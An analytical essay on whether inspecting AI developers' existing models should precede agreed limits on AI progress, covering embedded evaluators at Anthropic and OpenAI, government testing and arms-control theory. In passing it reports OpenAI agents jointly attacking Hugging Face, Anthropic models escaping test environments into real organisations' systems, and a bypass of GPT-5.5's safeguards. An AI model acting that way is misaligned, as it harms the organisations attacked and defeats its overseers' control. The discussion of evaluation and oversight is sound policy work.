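No AI developer is publicly known to have demanded that its rivals' existing models be inspected before it slows its own work. Anthropic and OpenAI have given access to outside evaluators they chose, published some of their own measurements, and called for laws requiring every frontier developer to accept outside checks. They have not opened their models to competitors, and Anthropic turned down a request from China for access.

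### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) sets out a plan that begins with embedded evaluators. They would have employee-like access and check whether each frontier company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether models behave as their developers intend. They would examine training as well as finished models. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

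Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models. But *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An arms inspector would say that such a report may be correct but incomplete.

Amodei calls evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. His plan puts inspection before limits in the sense that, if the companies later agreed on a limit, the people checking it would already be on site and know the models and training records. He also expected voluntary standards to work better with permanent evaluators in place, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

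Amodei's proposal is still weaker than a demand for prior inspection. He wrote that the steps need not go strictly in order, so companies could agree on a limit before every evaluator had arrived. Anthropic also committed to the first step whether or not anyone else followed. The evaluators would mainly check whether a company was keeping its own promises, whereas in a baseline declaration under an arms treaty, a party tells the other side what it holds.

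Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours and said his company would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* reported. This would widen the gap between what companies have built and what outsiders can see, and so increase the need for inspection.

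### Who got into Anthropic

On 18 September, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, which would work through its AI business, Faculty. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expected to invest at least a billion dollars in the effort over five years. Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work directly, but said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

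On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter saying that, to be independent, evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine. Accenture seems to fail this test because it runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

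METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, is a more independent choice. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the models), according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

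Anthropic withheld the architecture because it feared that evaluators who also work for other companies might leak it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It said it would generally try to share such details when an assessment really needed them. Even METR's other researchers who work with Anthropic can't see what the six evaluators have found. If a company takes these precautions with an evaluator it picked, it would presumably take far stronger ones with inspectors from a rival government.

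The right to publish was harder to settle. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could say, to protect their trade secrets. Under the final terms, METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified, without revealing what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

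METR used its access to investigate, over several months, how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and published the results in November. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase probably came from AI doing the research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who knew only the public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a jump with Mythos, but the unreleased models made that argument untenable.

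This is good evidence that existing models can affect a decision about limits, because a government that had seen only released models might have thought it had more time. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration and some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk, so another government would have to take part of the argument on trust.

### OpenAI's narrower version

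OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It promised them access to source code, data, monitoring systems, researchers and models saved at different stages of training, as each assessment required. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Cannot see customer data, legal advice or model architecture |
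| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Cannot freely publish what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run |
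| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's six-person team will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

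Mowshowitz welcomes these arrangements but says they are nothing like the employee-level access Altman pledged. The evaluators can't read Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and the assessments are short. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job on Amodei's list. METR proposed a much broader survey of misbehaviour than OpenAI accepted.

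Some employees had reason to be cautious about talking to the evaluators. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on an earlier investigation. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, inspectors who depend on interviews will learn less from employees who fear losing their jobs.

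By December, Anthropic had kept most of its promise, with one evaluator, and OpenAI had started a weaker version. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz concludes that neither company was giving full employee-like access, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. There is no public record of Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer admitting evaluators on terms like METR's.

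### Outside reviews of finished systems

The three researchers had worked on the investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examined what had happened. In its account of 26 August, which covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

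A review like this can establish what a system did, which is much more reliable than predicting what it might do. But it covers only the incident and depends on the company's records. METR proposes that such investigations include reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. It was also looking into incidents at Anthropic, whose models had got out of test environments and into the systems of real organisations. METR wanted to examine internal incidents at OpenAI as well, but the November agreement doesn't provide for this.

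Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models before their release. Mowshowitz recounts in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the institute examined an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and later found the final version substantially stronger. METR also tested an early version during a limited period in March 2026. Both organisations therefore first tested a model that Anthropic was still improving.

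The institute's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring had a similar problem. After six hours, its experts found a general way around the safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. OpenAI said it had fixed this and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all the serious methods they knew of. But the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI released the model anyway. No rule requires a company to wait for a government tester's approval.

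American developers have similar arrangements with their own government. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements that gave a federal testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The companies can stop cooperating, and the Trump administration has cancelled an earlier requirement that developers share safety test results with the government, as AP notes in *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

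On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. The 308-word accord is voluntary and encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". An audit need not involve testing a model, so two companies could both follow the accord and let outsiders learn very different things.

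CNBC reported that nobody had settled who would pay these outsiders, how much they would see or whom they would report to. OpenAI presented its four agreements in November as fulfilling the accord, which is plausible because the accord requires little. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". For Google, Meta and xAI, the accord is the main public commitment to outside examination, and it does not oblige them to show anyone an unreleased model.

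### What companies disclose about themselves

Companies have also published facts that outsiders could not easily have discovered. OpenAI released its perplexity figures in November alongside Pachocki's proposal for common limits. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. Experts said the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

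Axios had also reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. If they are right, a limit on future models would leave the companies holding systems too dangerous for the public. Outsiders know about these concerns only because employees talked to a reporter, and about the encryption attack only because Anthropic decided to publish it.

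When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 model in April, it said the model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, which gives the public more access to finished models than Anthropic or OpenAI does. But a company can choose which models to publish.

### Rivals and the size of the lead

The New York Times reported that a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos and that the company refused. The request was not an official one from the Chinese government, and access can mean permission to use a model rather than to inspect its weights or safeguards. The refusal therefore doesn't show how Anthropic would answer a proposal for mutual inspection, though it fits the company's policy of not selling to businesses based in China. Anthropic might not be free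 to accept such a proposal, since the Commerce Department ordered it in June to suspend foreign access to two of its models.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, comes closest to setting a condition about rivals. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that unilateral promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is on a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

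To apply this rule, Anthropic has to judge how good its competitors' models are, including those they have not released. If it had a model that it couldn't yet make safe, it could stop for six months and still lead a rival that was a year behind, but not one that was two months behind. In November, Amodei put the usual gap between the leading American companies at a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese developers at no more than a year, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). With leads that short, a single unreleased model could change whether Anthropic can stop without falling behind.

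Inspecting competitors would give Anthropic a better estimate of its lead, but its policy does not make its restraint depend on an inspection. The company relies on its own judgement, so it could decide that its lead is too small whenever stopping would be expensive.

Anthropic has slowed some of its work without asking rivals to prove anything. It postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It also bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping with research on later models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents.

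Sacks argued in September that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down whenever they liked because they had a "duopoly" at the frontier. "Go ahead," he wrote in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He also told them to stop pretending that evaluators needed to police competitors who weren't at the frontier. His argument works for a short delay, as Anthropic showed, but is weaker for a long one because Google's releases suggest that other companies are close enough to catch up.

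### Compulsory checks and the charge of regulatory capture

Some developers want the law to settle the problem. In a 9 September essay by its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four bills pending in California, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. Axios reported on 2 December that several companies had made proposals within hours of one another on 30 November.

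Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, along with the waiting period before a new model could help build the next one. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

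Of these proposals, Amodei's would do most to get existing models inspected. If the law placed evaluators in every American frontier company, Anthropic wouldn't need to ask Google or xAI for access, and none of them would have to show its models to a competitor. The evaluations would still not reveal what Chinese developers had built. Hassabis's principle of human control, like other rules on how AI is used, would not require an inventory of models.

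Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, while companies that make many small custom models cannot. He had accused Anthropic of the same strategy in October 2025. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that in August 2026 he compared a proposed standards body, which he said Amodei and Hassabis both supported, to a government licensing office where every new model would wait in a queue.

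The objection about cost is reasonable, because a team of six evaluators would be a minor expense for Anthropic but a serious one for a start-up with 20 employees. Congress could exempt small developers, but safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly those that anyone can download and modify. An exemption also wouldn't address the objection from start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam that when rules apply only to the largest companies, those companies get to write them.

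The capture theory doesn't explain everything Amodei asked for. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and he says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. A company mainly seeking protection would probably have asked for the opposite on both. But Anthropic earlier shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

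## Should inspection come before a limit, alongside it or after it?

A government that accepts a limit on AI gives up something valuable, so it has good reason to ask, before signing, what the other side has. But if inspection came first, developers would go on training models while the inspectors worked, and the inspectors might never be able to say that they had found everything. The limit and the inspection could also start together, as they would under a 2025 draft agreement that sets deadlines for finding specified chips.

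### Reasons to inspect first

Negotiators may set a limit at the wrong level if they don't know what already exists. A rule against new base models scoring below 0.70 on log-perplexity would hold back only one side if the other already had a model at 0.68. Existing models also affected the limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but between 50 and 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025, and anyone could download many of them. MIRI therefore added a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models.

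Governments can correct a limit after it starts, though. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. An inspection also wouldn't settle the main uncertainty, which is how much training makes a model dangerous. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that nobody knows this. The argument for inspecting first is stronger for a cap on capability, where correcting a mistake could mean telling one side to stop using a model it already relies on.

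A hidden stock of chips could defeat the limit. MIRI's researchers reject tracking only newly made chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the world total. They don't trust voluntary declarations either, since each government would assume the other was hiding something.

This is a good argument for inspecting, but a weaker one for inspecting first. Before an agreement is signed, inspectors see only what the host chooses to show them, whereas afterwards they can have a right of entry, as they did under the INF Treaty. An early count also misses any chips that arrive the following month. The advantage of inspecting first is that a government can walk away before it has restrained itself.

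That chance may be worth more than it seems if governments find it hard to withdraw later. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Washington wants to protect the arms control process and is therefore "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations. On this view, the United States keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The record is more mixed, however. Western governments delayed the treaty on conventional forces in Europe until the Soviet Union corrected its figures, and the United States left the INF Treaty over a Russian missile, although only after years of complaints.

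A country that is behind has a further reason to insist on inspection first, because it won't want to freeze a gap it can't measure. Public releases may understate the American lead, so a Chinese leader who accepted a freeze might be accepting a larger disadvantage than those releases show.

But measuring the gap between the leader and the follower could make a deal less likely. A larger gap than expected would give the follower more reason to refuse a freeze, and a smaller one might leave the leader with less to gain from it. A common ceiling handles this problem better than a freeze, because the follower needs to know only whether the leader has already passed the ceiling.

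### Reasons not to wait

While inspectors work, developers train better models and inspection gets harder. According to MIRI's researchers, the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If inspectors had to rule out a hidden stock of 90,000 chips today, they would have to rule out one of 30,000 in a year and 10,000 in two years to give the same assurance. The researchers also think governments probably don't have large secret AI facilities yet, but might build them once they see what is at stake.

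They also want to act quickly because a model trained during the delay might be able to cause a catastrophe merely by running. Their draft mainly restricts training and lets people go on using current models, but an agreement would have to control the use of such a model as well, which would require much more intrusive checks.

A government that knows inspectors are coming can also prepare for them. The Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 weapons east of the Urals while it was still negotiating the treaty that would have counted them. A government could move chips more easily than tanks, and model weights more easily still.

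Inspectors may never be able to show that a declaration is complete. Even in South Africa, where the government mostly cooperated, they wouldn't say categorically that it was. For chips, a government could decide in advance how large a hidden stock it can tolerate and stop looking once inspectors have ruled out a stock larger than that. It can't do this for models, because even one hidden copy matters, and a copy fits on a pocket-sized drive. A government that won't sign until it has a full account of the other side's models is therefore setting a condition that nobody can meet.

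This makes the demand convenient for a government that doesn't want a deal. As War on the Rocks points out, Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies offer would give the United States valuable intelligence if the Soviet Union accepted and a propaganda victory if it refused. Critics suspect China of similar tactics and, according to ChinaFile, expect it to use AI talks as cover for complaints about American export controls.

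Other governments cannot easily tell whether a demand for proof is sincere or tactical. The government making the demand can help by saying beforehand what evidence would satisfy it and by what date it would then sign. If it receives that evidence and asks for more, the others will at least have learned something about its intentions.

### When inspection helps an attacker

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) contains the most developed theory of why governments refuse inspection. Coe and Vaynman start from the fact that building weapons is expensive, so two rivals should often be able to agree on limits that leave both better off, yet they rarely do. The usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state that wants to prove it isn't cheating can let inspectors in. Something must also make states reluctant to do that.

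Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is keeping the deal. A visit to check that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. Any agreement therefore has to be transparent enough to deter cheating without endangering the inspected state. They call this tension the transparency–security trade-off.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. The terms are:

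- τ, the chance that monitoring catches the state if it tries to arm in a given period
- λ, the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period
- k, the cost of the attempt
- G, how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than if the monitors caught it without them
- S, what the deal is worth to the state, which it loses if the deal ends

If we leave out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, the state will keep the deal when:

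(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is what the state can expect to lose by cheating. The deal ends if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and the monitors notice. The right side is what the state can expect to gain, minus the cost.

Suppose λ is 0.1, k is 1, S is 30 and G is 100. The right side is then 9, and τ has to be at least 0.22. If the weapons are more decisive and G is 200, the right side rises to 19 and τ has to be at least 0.59. Now suppose that monitoring good enough to catch more than half of all attempts would reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the deal. An agreement is possible in the first case, because any τ between 0.22 and 0.5 meets the minimum without revealing enough to prompt an attack. No level of monitoring works in the second case, because the minimum of 0.59 is already above 0.5.

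Only one state in the article's model might arm, but Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both states might, as the United States and China could with AI.

Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that concealed those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so anyone who inspected it would learn how to get past his guards. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

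Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would show how small its stocks were. The head of its navy ministry worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in shipyards, but reached no agreement on armies or aircraft. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept the same inspections at home.

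As these cases show, a government may turn inspectors away because it has something banned, because it wants to hide that it is weaker than others think, or because it fears what the inspectors' employers would do with the information. A refusal alone does not establish which of these reasons applies.

### Does the trade-off apply to AI?

The trade-off applies differently to chips and to models. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be mild when the things to be limited are large, slow to produce, kept at few sites and easy to tell from civilian goods, and when those sites hold few other secrets. Big AI data centres meet most of these conditions. They are hard to hide, so counting the chips in a commercial one would reveal little to an attacker beyond what satellites already show.

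Military use of AI chips is hard to identify because hospitals, banks and armies use the same chips. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how states may want to curb military competition over such a technology without giving up its valuable civilian uses. Counting chips doesn't show how they are being used. Inspectors need to look at the work running on them, some of which may be military or commercially secret.

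The trade-off is much worse for AI models than for missiles. An inspector can't take a missile home, but could copy a model's weights or remember a training method. The monitoring state could then use what it learned to build up its own forces, which is one of the dangers Coe and Vaynman's model covers.

The United States and China would probably object to different parts of an inspection. American companies have the better models, so the United States has more to lose by opening them to inspectors. China is the more closed society, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to reveal more in a country whose government controls the press and conceals much of what it does. China also has particular reason to guard a list of its data centres.

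Some technical information is less sensitive. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most leading companies in both countries probably already understand the general measures of progress across the industry, so publishing them is unlikely to alter the balance. If that is right, developers could compare existing models on a common test with little effect on that balance. The argument is much less convincing for the details of one company's unreleased model, such as its architecture, which Anthropic withheld even from METR.

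Coe and Vaynman suggest ways to ease the trade-off. A neutral body could inspect and report only whether a state was complying, provided both states trusted it not to leak. Better sensors could let each side see more from outside. The American negotiators of the INF Treaty found a similar solution for a Soviet missile factory, a sensor at the gate that could recognise a banned missile without revealing how the permitted ones worked. The secure rooms and yes-or-no tests proposed for AI are also meant to raise the chance of catching a violation without increasing leaks.

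In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state refrains from exploiting what it learns because it values the deal. Before an agreement is signed, it has no deal to lose, so it could inspect, keep what it learned and leave without signing. A government asked to accept inspection first would take that risk before getting anything in return, so it is more likely to refuse than if the same inspections were part of an agreement.

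### What a delay costs

A common measure of AI progress is the length of task a model can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need to do it. If that length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/4) during a delay of T months. The table starts from a model that can complete a 10-hour task.

| Delay | Growth | Task length at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 1.7-fold | 17 hours |
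| 6 months | about 2.8-fold | 28 hours |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 80 hours |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 640 hours |

The INF Treaty allowed about three months for baseline inspections after it took effect, and the main work in South Africa took almost 24 months. If the length of tasks that AI models can handle keeps doubling every four months, it would grow eightfold during a year-long inspection, and the models at the end would be very different from those the inspectors saw at the start. The doubling might slow down, and a model that handles tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous. But even at half this pace, task length would grow almost threefold in a year.

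The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that AI control needs time above all, rather than chips, energy or money, and that the United States and China could create some. A delay before a limit starts uses up time instead, and developers are free to race during it.

The political opportunity may disappear too. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to a summary by the New Books Network. If opportunities arise this way, they may not last long enough for a thorough inspection.

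### A simple test

A rough calculation can show when waiting is worthwhile. It is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real values. Waiting for an inspection pays if:

q × d × H > c × T

Here q is the chance that the other side has a hidden stock big enough to defeat the limit, and d is the chance that the inspection would find it. H is the harm averted by finding it, c is the harm done by each month without a limit, and T is the delay in months. H and c must be measured on the same scale.

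Suppose q is 0.2, d is 0.5, H is 100 and c is 2. The left side is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 and the right side is 2T, so waiting pays only if the inspection takes less than five months. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| A hidden stock is more likely (q = 0.5) | 12.5 months |
| The host restricts access (d = 0.2) | 2 months |
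| The demand has a 5% chance of sinking a deal worth 100 | 2.5 months |
| Monthly harm starts at 2 and doubles every four months | About 3.6 months |

In the fourth row, the 5% chance of losing a deal worth 100 subtracts 5 from the left side. In the last row, the total harm grows faster than 2T because each month is worse than the one before.

The values also depend on one another. A government with a large hidden stock is the most likely to restrict access, so d may well be low when q is high. A suspicious negotiator therefore can't simply raise q and conclude that a long inspection is worthwhile.

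H is the easiest value to exaggerate, because it should include only what the government gains by finding the hidden stock before the limit starts. If inspectors would find the same chips three months into the agreement, they would still prevent most of the harm. Lowering H from 100 to 30 for this reason cuts the acceptable delay to six weeks. Waiting makes more sense if the hidden stock could do irreversible damage within those three months, as a secret model already speeding up AI research might, or if the government would find it very hard to leave the agreement after joining.

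### A freeze with a deadline for declarations

If a limit starts while the inspection is under way, c × T shrinks, because the limit restrains developers during those months. A temporary freeze could do this. For example, the United States and China could stop new training runs above 10^26 FLOP for six months, declare their chips and largest models by day 60, and admit inspectors from day 61. The freeze would end on day 180 unless both agreed to extend it. Iran's interim nuclear limits and its separate timetable for old questions worked roughly this way.

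A freeze also needs some checking, but only of large training runs at the biggest sites. If one side failed to declare anything by day 60, the other would have lost only two months. Developers could still buy chips, gather data and plan their next models during the freeze, so they would make up some of the delayed progress soon after it ended.

Chinese negotiators might refuse a six-month freeze because it would preserve the American lead and could easily last six years. American companies would refuse to stop the training jobs their expensive data centres were built for, and Trump has ruled out very costly limits. American sceptics of arms control would expect Washington to keep extending the freeze after China had stopped observing it.

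### Limits that tighten with the baseline

The parties could also start with a loose limit and tighten it as inspectors confirm more of the declarations. For example, they could start with a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which requires inspectors to rule out a hidden stock of about 100,000 chips, and lower it to 10^26 once inspectors were confident that they could rule out a stock of about 10,000. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, reasoned similarly about moderate and deep cuts in missiles.

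The weakness is that a government can keep the loose cap, if it prefers it, by obstructing the inspectors. The agreement could reverse this incentive by lowering the cap on a fixed date for any party that had blocked access. Someone would then have to decide whether refusing access was obstruction or a reasonable precaution, and neither government would readily let the other decide.

MIRI would probably reject the loose starting point. Its researchers argue that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, so governments should set low limits from the beginning. Companies would also object, because they plan data centres years ahead and wouldn't know which cap would apply when a building was finished. Military officials in both countries might accept the early inspections but resist the later ones, because inspectors would then need to search smaller and more secret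 sites.

### Trials before signature

Governments could also test inspection methods together while they negotiate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear explosions in 1988. Each country might offer one commercial data centre. Inspectors from the other would count the chips, try to confirm a declared training run and attach their sensors, while a separate team tried to fool them. Shih and colleagues, a team of Chinese and Western researchers, discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. Baker and colleagues say that pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat the equipment would help determine whether governments have a choice of tested technologies when they need them.

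A trial adds little delay, since the negotiators don't have to wait for it. Neither side has to reveal its total stock, but this also means a trial can't show whether either side is hiding anything. A trial doesn't guarantee a quick agreement either. After the 1988 experiment, the two governments needed almost two more years to agree on verification terms.

Few people would reject a trial outright, but many could slow it down. Security officials would worry about a rival's equipment next to their country's chips, and a company might not want its data centre chosen. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that concerns over access, verification, security and relative advantage could upset any discussion of AI safety between the two governments. People who want an immediate halt would see a trial as an excuse to put off a limit.

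In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic. If each government only managed risks at home, neither would need to inspect the other, and neither would have much reason to refuse the arrangement. But neither could count on the other's restraint, so this would be a poor basis for a limit that required large sacrifices.

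### The order in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft agreement would start a limit and an inspection together. Its ban on large training runs would take effect when the agreement does. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every AI chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, move the chips into declared facilities or monitor them where they are, and hand over a register of their locations, types and serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

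An appendix explains which chips the authorities would look for first:

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time needed to break the 10^24 FLOP limit | Monitoring starts by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The times assume that each chip achieves about 10^15 operations a second, which is optimistic. Except for the very largest clusters, each deadline falls around the time a cluster of that size could first break the limit. The authorities therefore don't need a complete inventory on the first day, since the clusters they haven't yet found are too small to do much harm in the meantime. The appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters, but the main text allows only 120 days for all of them, and MIRI would have to clarify which applies.

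Consolidating the chips makes them easier to watch, and also easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. MIRI counts this as an advantage because it could deter violations. But Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that a government that feared a surprise attack might refuse to join because of this vulnerability alone.

After the chips have been located, inspectors would check what they are being used for, using cameras, power measurements, reruns of declared work and people on site. If the technical body decides it can't tell whether some chips are being used to break the rules, their owner would have to switch them off. Doubt would therefore hurt the country whose chips are hard to check. If inspection had to come before the limit, doubt would delay the limit, so a country that dislikes the limit would benefit from creating doubt.

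The draft leaves people free to run existing models but restricts how much further training those models get. It does not require anyone to find every copy, which would be hopeless for models that anyone can download.

MIRI still wants some checking before the agreement. Governments would use their intelligence services to estimate where the other side's chips are, and would consider voluntarily disclosing their own main sites. MIRI also sketches a longer route in which the United States and China exchange confidential reports each year on their most important AI systems, including data centre locations. They would then test ways of checking chip use while they negotiate the main limits. Under the draft, inspections would start on the day the deal takes effect.

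MIRI admits that neither government currently has the political will for this. The ban would require the United States to give up its lead, and its threshold is below the computing used for many existing models. The United States has also objected to international control in principle. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the United Nations in September 2025, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China a veto over the technical body's decisions, but American companies would still have Chinese inspectors in their data centres.

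The US government had much narrower aims for its talks with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", according to AI Safety in China. The two governments could cooperate on that without counting each other's chips.

China might stop supporting multilateral oversight if it had to declare its chips for the register. MIRI's researchers think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into the country. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include them, and the United States would learn from it how badly its export controls had failed and where to find the chips. Chinese officials would want a promise that the United States wouldn't punish the buyers or cut off further supplies, and an American government would find that promise hard to defend at home. Without it, China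 would have a strong reason to leave out the smuggled chips, which are the ones sales records are least likely to reveal.
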